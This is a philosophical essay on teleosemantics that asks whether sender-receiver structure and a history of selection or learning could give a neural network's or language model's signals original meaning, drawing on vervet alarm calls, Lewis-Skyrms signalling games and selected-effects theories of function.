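# Teleosemantics and artificial systems: whether senders, receivers and a history of selection can make a machine's signals meaningful

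## What teleosemantics is and what it asks of a machine

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind and language about how one thing comes to represent another. On these theories, what a state or signal represents depends on the functions of the mechanisms that make and use it. In most versions, those functions depend on the history that kept such mechanisms in existence. Philosophers developed the theories for animals and brains, but a similar question arises for machines. A person can read a fuel gauge as being about fuel, or a lamp that one robot flashes at another as being about food. When a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by predicting it, writes that uranium is denser than lead, a person can read the sentence as being about uranium. The question is whether these signals would still be about anything if nobody were there to read them.

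A *representation*, here, is a state or signal that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Its *content* is what must be the case for it to be correct or, if it works more like a command, the result its user has to bring about. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a signal is produced but the condition it stands for does not hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. For example, a belief counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others.

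Engineers built the fuel gauge to move with the petrol and drivers learned to read it, and it is about petrol because they take it that way. Meaning of this sort is *derived*, because it depends on an outside interpreter. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why not all meaning can be derived. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means what it does because English speakers associate it with the thought that Elvis once visited Paris. If that thought got its meaning from a second thought that interprets it, the second would need a third, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have *original* meaning, which does not depend on other meaningful states. Teleosemantics is a theory of original meaning. Everybody agrees that machines have derived meaning, so the dispute is over whether they have any original meaning.

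### Why correlation is not enough

Correlation is the obvious candidate for a source of original meaning. Smoke correlates with fire, and the rings in a stump correlate with the age of the tree. In a sense, smoke means fire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* allows, and it does so without anyone interpreting it. If correlation were enough, many of the states inside machines would already have original meaning, because they correlate with things outside the machine.

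Smoke cannot misrepresent fire. If someone runs for the exit when a smoke machine fills a concert hall, the mistake is in that person's interpretation of the smoke. Fred Dretske, one of the founders of teleosemantics, called the relation between smoke and fire *indication* and defined it in a way that rules out error. A state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and, given certain background conditions, P(C | R) = 1, so smoke cannot indicate a fire that isn't there.

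Loosening the relation so that a state represents whatever causes it does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who has a belief state that cats usually cause but that a small fox causes one day. We would naturally say that Joan wrongly believes there is a cat. But if the state represents whatever causes it, its content is *a cat or a small fox*, and Joan is right. Every apparent error widens the content in the same way, so no state is ever wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It applies directly to a camera system that labels a fox "cat", because the label is correct if causes alone determine what it represents.

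Functions supply the missing standard, one that a thing can fail to meet. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage prevents it from secreting any. A list of what the damaged gland does now would not reveal this function, so most teleosemanticists look to the past. They define the *proper function* of a thing as the effect that explains why selection kept or copied things of its kind. (There are other accounts of function, and the selection need not act on genes.) The standard is descriptive, because someone who attributes a function to the gland is only reporting something about how such glands came to exist. On this account, a false representation can count as a kind of failure to perform a function.

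### The vervet's alarm call

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) tested whether the calls alone could produce the right escape behaviour. They hid a loudspeaker near free-ranging groups in Kenya, played recorded calls when no predator was about, and filmed the listeners for ten seconds before and after. Monkeys tended to run into trees in response to leopard calls, look up in response to eagle calls and look down in response to snake calls, but they did not respond this way every time. When the monkeys were on the ground, at least one looked down in 14 of 19 trials with the snake call, compared with 1 of 19 with the leopard call and 4 of 14 with the eagle call. At least one climbed a tree in only 8 of the 19 leopard-call trials.

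Vervet monkeys' responses to alarm calls are specific to the threat. A vervet soon stops responding to one individual's leopard call if she hears it repeatedly with no leopard nearby, but *Function in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996) reports that she still responds strongly to the same individual's eagle call.

Papineau uses the vervets to show how a function can give a signal its content. The caller is the *sender*, the mechanism that makes a signal in response to some condition, and the listener is the *receiver*, the mechanism that acts or computes on it. (Ruth Millikan, whose version of the theory has drawn the most discussion, mostly writes "producer" and "consumer".) On his analysis, the content depends on what the listeners do. If they respond in a way that suits an approaching eagle, the call means *eagle*, and it would still mean that even if callers regularly gave it in response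 to fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes. This also stops the regress of interpretation, because a listener interprets the call by acting and doesn't need a further thought with a meaning of its own.

Papineau then supposes, without claiming that it is true of real vervets, that the great majority of eagle calls are false alarms. Selection could well favour monkeys that call on slight evidence, because a needless glance upward does little harm and an undetected eagle may kill. Most calls would then be false, but false alarms would still be no part of the call's function, because only the calls made with an eagle overhead ever benefited the monkeys. Papineau compares the calls to sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so. A signal that fails nine times in ten hardly correlates with what it signals, but it can keep its function if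 the rare successes matter enough.

Infant vervets provide examples of actual errors. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) recounts that infants give eagle calls to a wide range of birds and even to falling leaves, while adults give them almost exclusively to the martial eagle. If teleosemantics is right about the call, an infant's eagle call at a falling leaf is a very clear case of misrepresentation.

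Later work has complicated the textbook example. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, measured the acoustic features of recorded calls and found that a statistical classifier could assign 98.7% of the females' alarm calls to the right predator. When they added similar-sounding calls from fights between monkeys, the figure fell to 71.4%. The "chutter" that vervets give to snakes also occurs when two groups clash. Listeners seem to use context to interpret the calls. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a male's alarm bark to eight females, once to each during an encounter between groups and once at a quiet time, and the females looked towards the loudspeaker for less time during the encounter. The experiment was small and used recordings of a single male, but it fits the acoustic results,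 and together they suggest that the content of some calls is less specific than the name of a predator. The results do not show that the calls lack a function, but they make it risky to infer a signal's content from one neat pairing of signal and cause, and there is no reason to expect neater pairings inside a machine.

Fischer goes further and holds, following the philosopher Paul Grice, that the calls have only "natural meaning", the kind that smoke has, because they lack the arbitrary conventions of human words. She is surely right about the conventions. A teleosemanticist can agree and still reply that the calls differ from smoke, because smoke does not have the function of getting anyone to safety and so cannot fail to perform it.

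### The requirement in four parts

Stated generally, in the form closest to Millikan's, the requirement on a meaningful signal has four parts:

1. a sender, which makes the signal in response to some condition;
2. a receiver, which acts or computes on the signal;
3. a history of selection that gave both of them functions and fitted them to work together;
4. a rule that, given those functions, fixes the content of the signal.

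The first three parts concern whether a state represents anything, and the fourth concerns what it represents. In Papineau's version of the rule, the receiver responds to signal R with behaviour B and has the function of achieving some end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For the eagle call, R is the call, B is looking up or running for cover, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle. Other teleosemantic theories use other rules, some of which depend more on the sender.

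Sender and receiver can be parts of the same animal. Papineau finds it plausible that a vervet also has brain states that its visual system produces and its motor system uses, and the same analysis gives those states contents. The history can also be of more than one kind. Fischer concludes that the link between a type of predator and a type of call is largely hard-wired in these monkeys, whereas learning shapes how listeners respond. Natural selection would then account for most of the sender's function, and learning for a good part of the receiver's. This matters for machines, which have no genes but go through what engineers call learning.

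One of Fischer's own experiments shows what the sender contributes to the requirement. She and her colleagues flew a drone over green monkeys, West African relatives of the vervets. The monkeys gave calls that resembled the vervets' eagle calls, and some ran for cover. When the researchers played back the drone's sound alone over the next days, the monkeys scanned the sky. For a listening monkey, the drone's buzz and a companion's call work in much the same way, because both prompt a useful response that she has learned. They differ on the sender's side, because nobody kept or copied drones for the warning their buzz gave monkeys. By Millikan's standard, the call is a representation and the buzz is only a sign, like smoke.

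*Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces the programme to Millikan and Papineau in the mid-1980s. At about the same time, Dretske repaired his earlier theory by proposing that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, even if it sometimes fails to indicate it. Karen Neander later tied the content of perceptual states to the causes that a sensory system has the function of responding to. Nicholas Shea keeps a role for history but does not divide systems into sender and receiver, because some highly interconnected systems do not separate cleanly that way. A large neural network may be one of them, so a machine that fails the four-part test could still pass Shea's.

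The main opponents of teleosemantics are philosophers who trace original meaning to consciousness, along with Tyler Burge, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. Burge objects that the theory attributes representations to plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing. According to the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Hutto and Myin deny that anything short of language is genuine representation.

### Neural networks and language models in outline

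Most of the machines in dispute are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Once training is over, the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the units' temporary numerical states while the network processes one input. If a network contains inner signals, activations are the natural candidates, with earlier parts of the network as senders and later parts as receivers.

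Nobody writes the weights by hand. A network typically starts with random ones. During training it receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far the output was from the target. *Gradient descent* then changes each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. Training repeats this update over a very large number of examples. The procedure adjusts a single network rather than breeding many and discarding the worse ones, which is one reason philosophers can disagree about whether it is a kind of selection.

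An activation lasts for a moment and may never occur again in exactly that form, so selection cannot have preserved that particular activation. The same is true of a single call by a particular vervet. Millikan holds that a new item of this kind can have a *derived function*, which it gets from the functions of whatever produced it. In a network, then, a history of selection can give activations functions only through the weights that help produce them.

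Developers train language models in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss is high when it gives low probability to the piece that actually follows. In the later rounds, called *post-training*, developers train the model on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on results that a person or program can check, such as whether code runs. Success in pre-training depends on matching the text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that when developers train a model for factual accuracy, success depends on how the world is. If that training gives the model's states a function at all, the function may be *world-involving*, meaning that its success depends on things outside the text or data that the model processes.

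### Content, understanding and consciousness

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's vectors, the lists of numbers that make up its activations, are ever about dogs, uranium, elections or rainstorms. They say explicitly that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. In a comment on their post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but the claim about content does not require the thermometer or the model to understand anything.

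The visual system offers a good example of content without understanding. One of its mechanisms detects the edges of physical objects, and others use its output to build representations of whole objects. Papineau counts the edge detector's outputs as representations of edges because the later mechanisms treat them in ways appropriate to edges. Nobody would say that the edge detector understands edges. Understanding presumably takes more than one state with one job, so a person could accept that some activation in a language model represents uranium while doubting that the model understands any chemistry.

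Consciousness is harder to set aside, because the two sides dispute whether meaning can be separated from it. A philosopher who thinks that only conscious states have original meaning will not grant that a machine could have meaning without consciousness. Papineau accepts that conscious states represent, but he denies that they do so because they are conscious. He thinks that states with the same conscious properties could have represented different things or nothing at all, and that states that are not conscious can represent in the fullest sense. The teleosemantic case for machines concerns only content, and it depends on Papineau being right that states can represent without being conscious.

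## How a signal works between a sender and a receiver

Nobody watched the vervets' eagle call acquire its use, so we cannot learn from them how a meaningless sound comes to mean *eagle*. The philosopher David Lewis described a model in which every step can be examined. In *Convention* (1969), he defended the idea that meaning can rest on convention, which W. V. Quine had attacked. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) write in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the enemy was coming by land and two meant by sea.

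### Lewis's signalling game

One of several *states* of the world occurs at random. The sender sees the state and sends one of several *signals*. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of several *acts*. Each state has exactly one right act. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are two states, two signals (red and blue) and two acts. The sender and receiver can each follow one of four fixed rules, which makes sixteen pairings. Only two of these succeed every time. In one, the sender sends red in state 1 and blue in state 2, and the receiver does act 1 on red and act 2 on blue. In the other, both players swap the colours. Lewis called a pairing that always succeeds a *signalling system*. It is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own rule. Red is no better suited to state 1 than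 blue is, so if red means state 1, it does so by convention.

Lewis's players were rational, and each knew what the other knew. They don't help explain original meaning, because they already have thoughts about the states and about each other. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, kept the game but replaced the players' reasoning with natural selection or very crude learning.

### Learning a code from nothing

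The learning works like drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, with balls labelled with signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, with balls labelled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball for each option, so both players begin by choosing at random. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal named on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act named on it. Both put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from, and if the act was wrong, the urns stay as they were.

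Suppose the first round is state 1, the sender draws red and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's state-1 urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the sender's chance of sending red in state 1 has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's chance of doing act 1 on red has risen by the same amount. The chance that they repeat both choices the next time state 1 comes up is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, up from 1/4.

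The same success also affects state 2, where nothing has happened yet. If the sender sends red there, the receiver now does the right act only 1/3 of the time, because its red urn holds more balls for act 1. If the sender sends blue, the receiver is still right half the time. Blue is therefore more likely than red to gain the next extra ball in state 2, although for now the pair does slightly worse in that state than pure chance (5/12 against 1/2). One chance success in state 1 has made one convention more likely than the other, and later successes tend to widen the gap.

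With two equally likely states, the learners reach a signalling system with probability one, according to a proof Skyrms cites. In Barrett's simulations (*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, 2006), the success rate was typically above 99.9% after a million rounds. Three runs in a thousand were still below 80% at that point but later succeeded too. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that the receiver need not know what the possible states are, and that neither player has to be aware that it is communicating.

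### Where learning and evolution get stuck

With more than two states, the same learners often settle on an imperfect code. In Barrett's simulations, which lasted a million rounds per run, 9.6% of runs failed to approach a signalling system with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The failures with eight states were mostly mild. More than half of all eight-state runs ended with a success rate between 75% and 87.5%, and every simulated game produced a code that did better than chance.

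In one of his failed runs with three states, A, B and C, the sender had come to use two signals for A, sending one 56% of the time and the other 44%. That left a single signal for both B and C. The receiver responded to it with act B 62% of the time and act C 38%, so it was right in about half of those rounds. Overall the pair succeeded two thirds of the time. This arrangement is called *partial pooling*, in which the sender uses the same signal for some states but keeps others apart. Neither player can improve on it alone. If the sender tried one of the A signals in state C, the receiver would do act A, and the receiver cannot tell B from C because the signal is the same.

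More practice does not reliably help. With four states, 19 of 100 runs still fell short of a perfect code after a hundred million rounds. Hu and colleagues proved that although the expected payoff rises as the game goes on, there is a positive probability that the sender and receiver settle permanently on an imperfect code. The codes that can last are those in which, whenever a signal covers several states, no other signal is used for any of them.

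Evolution runs into the same trouble. In the standard model, the *replicator dynamics*, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. If x is the share of a population that follows the strategy, then

dx/dt = x · (u − ū)

Here u is the average payoff to the strategy's followers, and ū is the average payoff to everyone. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends up at a signalling system. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty", but he later quotes this claim critically in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* and asks how far it generalises. It does not extend to three states. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, explains that some starting populations go to partial pooling and stay near it. If a signal is unused, a mutant sender that uses it for the pooled states may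 get the same response as everyone else, and so the same payoff. Selection then neither removes the mutant nor favours it.

A perfect code is even harder to reach when some states are more common than others. When one of Barrett's three states came up 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none of 100 runs reached a perfect code. In 37 of them the success rate was 80%, which a receiver could get by ignoring every signal and always doing the act that suits the common state. An eagle overhead is also a rare state, but a monkey that misses one may die, whereas the payoffs in the simple game are equal. Skyrms notes that the size of the payoffs also affects whether signalling evolves.

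All these failures depend on the details of the learning. When Barrett's players also removed a ball after each failure, down to a minimum of one of each kind, the success rate of four-state runs rose from 78.1% to 99.2%. The same penalty ruined performance in the eight-state game, where a milder one (two balls added for a success, one removed for a failure) worked very well. Extra signals also help, but they produce synonyms. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, a survey of such models, describes simulations in which learners' mistakes move a population out of partial pooling. Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that a different learning rule reaches an optimal code for any number of states, provided there are as many signals as states.

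Even a perfect code of this kind is limited, because each signal works as a whole, like a lantern, and not as a sentence made of words. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that when signals do have parts, the standard learners coordinate successfully but do not retain the partial information that each part carries, although modified learners can.

### Information that nobody uses

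Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes probabilities. For a signal M and a state S, the information in M about S is

log₂ [ P(S | M) / P(S) ]

Suppose two states are equally likely and a sender picks the matching signal 90% of the time. When red, the signal for state 1, arrives, the probability of state 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and log₂(0.9/0.5) = +0.85 bits. The probability of state 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. Skyrms calls these two numbers together the informational *content* of red. He calculates the *quantity* of information by averaging them, weighting each by the probability of its state given the signal: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−2.32) = 0.53 bits. A perfectly reliable signal would carry 1 bit.

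Nothing in this calculation mentions the receiver. The result depends only on how probable the states are and on what the sender does. Skyrms also applies the measure to acts, by asking how far the signal changes the probability of what the receiver will do. Comparing three receivers, all paired with the same 90% reliable sender, brings out the difference:

| What the receiver does | Information about the state | Information about the act | Success rate |
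|---|---|---|---|
| The act that matches the signal | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 90% |
| Act 1, whatever the signal | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| The opposite of the act that matches | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 10% |

If the receiver always does act 1, the signal still carries the same information about the state, but it has no use. The sender also has no incentive to keep its habits, because its payoff is the same whatever it sends. Under urn learning, for example, the sender would succeed in state 1 with either colour and add another ball of whichever colour it drew.

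Requiring the receiver to respond is not enough, because the receiver in the last row is completely sensitive to the signal and still does the wrong thing nine times in ten. Skyrms raises the extreme version of this case, in which both kinds of information are at their maximum and every act is wrong. He answers that information about the state gets through perfectly only if the receiver acts as it would if it had seen the state itself. That answer is sensible, but it brings in a standard of success that the probabilities don't contain and that teleosemantics gets from functions.

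### Millikan's demand for cooperation

Millikan requires that sender and receiver be adapted to each other. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* splits this requirement in two. The sender has the function of helping the receiver by producing a signal R when another condition S holds. The receiver has the function of bringing about some effect, and the simplest explanation of how it did so in the past has to mention S. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hide. Hiding wastes time and energy unless there is danger, so any explanation of why beavers kept the response has to mention danger.

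"Helping" seems to imply intentions, which a theory meant to explain meaning can't assume. Artiga replaces it with the idea that the two mechanisms evolved together, so that the sender normally performs its function only if the receiver is present and performs its own. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes the dependence as mutual, between devices "whose interests overlap and whose activities are beneficial to both".

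Skyrms's urns have this structure. Every ball the sender added is there because the receiver acted correctly in that round, and every ball the receiver added is there because the sender's signal led to that act. If this kind of learning can give a habit a function, the sender's and receiver's habits have functions that depend on each other. Millikan worked this out in 1984 without a formal model, as *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* remarks, and the signalling games supply much of what was missing.

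Biologists often set a weaker condition than Millikan does. John Maynard Smith defined a signal as a trait that changes another organism's behaviour to the sender's benefit, that evolved for this effect, and that works because the receiver's response evolved too. According to *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals*, this definition doesn't specify what determines a signal's content. It also doesn't require the particular signal to benefit the receiver. Millikan's condition is stricter because she uses the receiver's success to explain what the signal is about.

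### Content from what keeps the behaviour going

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, quantify this idea. They keep informational content as a useful notion and define another, *functional content*. A signal has functional content only if a selection process is holding the sender and receiver at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to that signal differently from at least one other. The functional content is the state, or mixture of states, that makes the response beneficial and so sustains the behaviour of both sender and receiver.

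To calculate it, they first work out each player's baseline, which is the average payoff the player would get without signals if the receiver always did the single act that was best for itself. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, they then calculate how much the response raises each player's payoff above its baseline, and take the smaller of the two gains. A state counts as zero unless both players gain. They weight each gain by the probability of the state given the signal, and scale the results to add up to 1.

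In Barrett's failed run, the pooled signal's informational content differs from its functional content. Without signals, a receiver facing three equally likely states would succeed 1/3 of the time. When it receives the pooled signal, it does act B 62% of the time and act C 38% of the time, so the pair gains 0.62 − 0.33 = 0.29 over the baseline in state B and 0.38 − 0.33 = 0.05 in state C. The two states are equally probable given the signal, so its informational content favours neither, but its functional content is about 86% B and 14% C. If the receiver did act B more than two thirds of the time, the pair would no longer gain over the baseline in state C, and the signal would mean only B.

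That last step causes a difficulty. Shea and colleagues describe another game, with three equally likely states but only two signals, in which the sender uses M1 for both state 1 and state 2. The receiver's response to M1 has a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and the baseline is also 4. State 2 therefore contributes no gain, and the functional content of M1 is state 1 alone. It should follow that M1 is false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, which is a third of all rounds, even though the players are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues do not say this, and they treat a later case as the first with false content. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, state 2 would be part of the content and every use of M1 would be true. A difference of 0.1 in payoff seems a poor reason to call a signal true or false. They do say that their formalisation is not meant to be final,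 and the problem seems to lie in the baseline rather than in the idea of tying content to what stabilises behaviour.

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proposes instead that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. On his view, a signal can have content before the players have settled into any equilibrium, as when two learners are still making mistakes. Functional content is stricter on this point and closer to teleosemantics, because it requires that something has been keeping the behaviour in place.

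### When interests conflict

Unlike Lewis's players, who always want the same thing, real senders and receivers often want different things. Shea and colleagues use functional content to distinguish two possible results of this difference.

In one of their games, the receiver could earn 10 if it knew whether it was in state 1 or state 2, because a different act suits each. The sender earns only 2 from those acts but 10 from a compromise act, which gives the receiver 8 in either state. So the sender uses a single signal for both states, and the receiver chooses the compromise. Skyrms counts this as deception, because the signal raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain. Shea and colleagues rightly disagree. The sender withholds which of the two states obtains, but the signal means *state 1 or state 2*, which is true every time, and the receiver is better off than it would be without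 signals.

Their example of real deception concerns mating. Males are of high or low quality and always want to mate, while females want to mate only with high-quality males. A male gets a payoff of 2 from mating and 1 from not mating, and displaying reduces this by 1/4 if he is high-quality and by 1/2 if he is low-quality. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from refusing. In one equilibrium, all the high-quality males and some of the low-quality ones display, and females accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male that displays then expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 − ½ = 1, which is what he would get by not displaying, so he has no reason to change.

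Half of the displays come from low-quality males, so a display makes neither quality more probable than the other. Its functional content is still *high quality*, because the male and the female both gain from her response only when the male is high quality. A low-quality male's display is therefore false, and a female who accepts him loses while he gains. Batesian mimicry, in which one kind of sender copies another's signal, harming the receiver, has the same structure, and *HOW SIGNALING GAMES EXPLAIN MIMICRY AT MANY LEVELS* models it as partial pooling.

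This equilibrium puts some strain on Millikan's picture of senders that help their receivers. A female that accepts a displaying male has an even chance of a payoff of 2 or 0, which averages 1, the same as she would get by refusing. The low-quality males cheat so often that females gain nothing on average by listening. The cooperation survives only in that all of the females' gains come from cases where the signal is true. In Papineau's imagined vervets, by contrast, listeners still benefit from listening even though most of the calls are false.

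In the Sir Philip Sidney game, one player can give up some of its payoff to signal need, and the other decides whether to give up a resource. In some equilibria, the signals are perfectly informative, yet both players do worse than they would without signals. Those signals have no functional content under Shea and colleagues' definition, and they are unsure whether to accept this result or revise the definition to avoid it. Honest signalling also may not prevail when interests differ. *Maynard Smith revisited* reports Huttegger and Zollman's finding that a mixed-strategy equilibrium in this game can be more likely to arise than the honest one.

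### Sender and receiver in one system

The sender and receiver can be parts of the same organism. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* defines a sender-receiver system as just a pair of coupled mechanisms, where the output of one is the input of the other. His other paper gives the example of the red-backed salamander. One mechanism in the animal responds to the smell of snakes in the water by producing an internal state, and another responds to that state by reducing foraging. The state means something like *predator around*, because foraging less only ever benefited salamanders when there was a predator.

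Cooperation arises more easily within one animal than between two. The salamander's mechanisms either survive together or get eaten together by a snake, which is close to the common payoff that Lewis assumed.

A mechanism can also be both sender and receiver. Skyrms describes chains in which the first member sees the state and signals to a second, which signals to a third, which acts. The middle member need not repeat the signal it received, and may translate between two codes. Another arrangement has four numbered states and two senders. One sender can tell only whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and the other can tell only whether its number is odd or even. The receiver has to combine their signals to find the right act. Simple reinforcement learning solved both problems in Skyrms's simulations.

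Senders and receivers are harder to identify in brains. Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Artiga quotes, objects that in a huge network of neurons, one neuron's firing might count as a signal, as the reception of a signal or as the sending of another, depending on how one divides up the network. Artiga replies that neuroscientists identify components and their roles all the time, and use evidence to argue about them. For example, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area both respond to faces. On one hypothesis, the occipital area does the early processing and sends its results to the fusiform area, and on another the order is reversed. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still recognise that something is a face, which counts against the first hypothesis.

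This answers the charge that any division is arbitrary, but evidence about a signal's route does not by itself show that the area at one end has the function of helping the area at the other. Artiga thinks that multiple connections, feedback loops and states far removed from any input or behaviour are serious problems for the simple sender-receiver model, and he looks to richer signalling models to deal with them. The layers of an artificial network raise some of the same problems.

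The sender and receiver can also be earlier and later stages of one system. An animal that sees food in the morning and returns for it at dusk has to rely on a memory formed that morning. The food is out of sight at dusk, so the later stage is like Lewis's receiver, which gets the signal but cannot see the state of the world. If the animal could look again, it would not need the memory. The mechanism that reads the memory may even overlap with the one that formed it. In many of the evolutionary models, the same individuals send on some occasions and receive on others. Their signals still acquire a use, because making a signal and acting on it only have to be different jobs.

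## Functions from natural selection, learning and design

The habits of Skyrms's urn learners last because they worked. Whether such habits have functions depends on what a function is. Most teleosemanticists use the *selected-effects theory*, a theory about bodily organs on which a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its kind.

### Why hearts are for pumping

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise. Both effects are regular and can be useful, since a doctor can detect a faulty valve by listening. But pumping is the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a test for distinguishing functions from by-products. X has the function of doing Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a noise.

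Wright's test assigns functions to some things that clearly have none. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's test releasing gas is its function. Millikan and Neander exclude such cases by requiring a history of selection among things of the same kind, and the leak does not descend from earlier leaks that were selected for releasing gas.

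The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the definition that Neander gave for organs in 1991. For the heart and pumping, it comes to three conditions:

1. The hearts of the animal's ancestors pumped blood.
2. Pumping contributed to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is their success in passing on genes through their own offspring and their relatives' offspring.
3. Because of that contribution, natural selection favoured the genes from which such hearts develop.

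Ancestral hearts also made a noise, but as far as anyone knows the noise did not increase fitness. If biologists discovered that the sound of a mother's heart had calmed infants, and that more infants had survived as a result, the noise would turn out to have a function as well.

A trait can lose a function that it was once selected for. Penguins' flippers and emus' wings descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but neither has the function of flight now. Some versions of the theory therefore base a trait's function only on recent selection. Recent selection can include the routine removal of harmful mutations, so an organ that has stopped changing can keep its function. If a trait doesn't vary for a while, selection can't act on it, and one proposal is that the trait keeps its function as long as it stays useful.

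### Why a thing can fail at its function

A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) explain that a thing's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present structure. Millikan thinks the part of her definition that most needs defending is its reliance on history rather than on what the item can do now.

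The main rival, Robert Cummins's systemic theory, defines a part's function as its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. The heart's function, for example, is what it contributes to circulation. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing, so the theory has trouble explaining why that heart is malfunctioning. Some defenders reply that biology can do without malfunction, and others that a malfunction is a statistically unusual performance. Neither reply helps a theory of representation much, because such a theory must allow for error, and errors can be common. In Papineau's imagined case, most of the eagle calls are false.

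The selected-effects theory implies that a perfect duplicate of a heart, formed by chance, would have no function, however well it pumped. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

### Selection within a lifetime

Natural selection cannot have given anyone a brain state with the function of responding to traffic lights, because traffic lights are too recent. Millikan and Papineau both proposed in 1984 that trial-and-error learning can also create functions. Garson and Papineau develop this idea for synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another.

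Suppose a rat enters a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron fires in response to red things and another in response to blue things, and each has a synapse onto a third neuron that makes the rat feed. The rat tries something red and gets food, then tries something blue and gets nothing, so its brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the other. The surviving synapse then has the function of causing feeding, because the brain kept it for doing that. It has this function even if the rat's ancestors never encountered red food.

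Real brains may learn in roughly this way. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, certain neurons release dopamine when a reward is unexpected. Garson and Papineau find it plausible that the dopamine strengthens the synapses that took part in the rewarded behaviour.

Justine Kingsbury objects that selection requires copying. Someone who considers two hypotheses and keeps one has sorted them, but neither hypothesis has had offspring, and neither has the rat's synapse. Marc Artiga has suggested that various kinds of learning do fit the model of reproduction. Someone might argue, for example, that a successful synapse helps its neuron get the nourishment to grow more synapses, which are then its offspring. Garson and Papineau think this is a stretch. A woman may have a second child because the first brought her joy, but that doesn't make the first child a parent of the second. They also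 see no reason to expect the later synapses to resemble the successful one more than the one that disappeared.

Instead, they follow an earlier proposal of Garson's and drop the requirement of copying. They require only that some members of a population last longer than others because of an effect they have. Kingsbury considers this condition far too weak. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because their hardness slows erosion, but surely rocks don't have the function of being hard.

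Garson and Papineau answer that the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense. Synapses compete, so one's success affects another's prospects, whereas one rock's erosion makes no difference to its neighbours. They add that biological selection is often cumulative, with later improvements building on earlier ones. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins a contest for a site in the brain can grow new branches, which could in theory compete again. But they hesitate to make cumulative selection a requirement for functions. The dark form of the peppered moth may have spread through polluted Manchester in a single step, and many would still say that its dark wings have the function of camouflage.

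Their answer therefore depends mainly on competition, which may not be enough. Boulders can presumably deflect waves onto their neighbours, so the hardness of one can affect how long the others last. It would still be odd to say that hardness was their function. Feedback may distinguish the cases better. The rat's brain keeps a synapse because of the meal that resulted, while a boulder lasts because it is hard.

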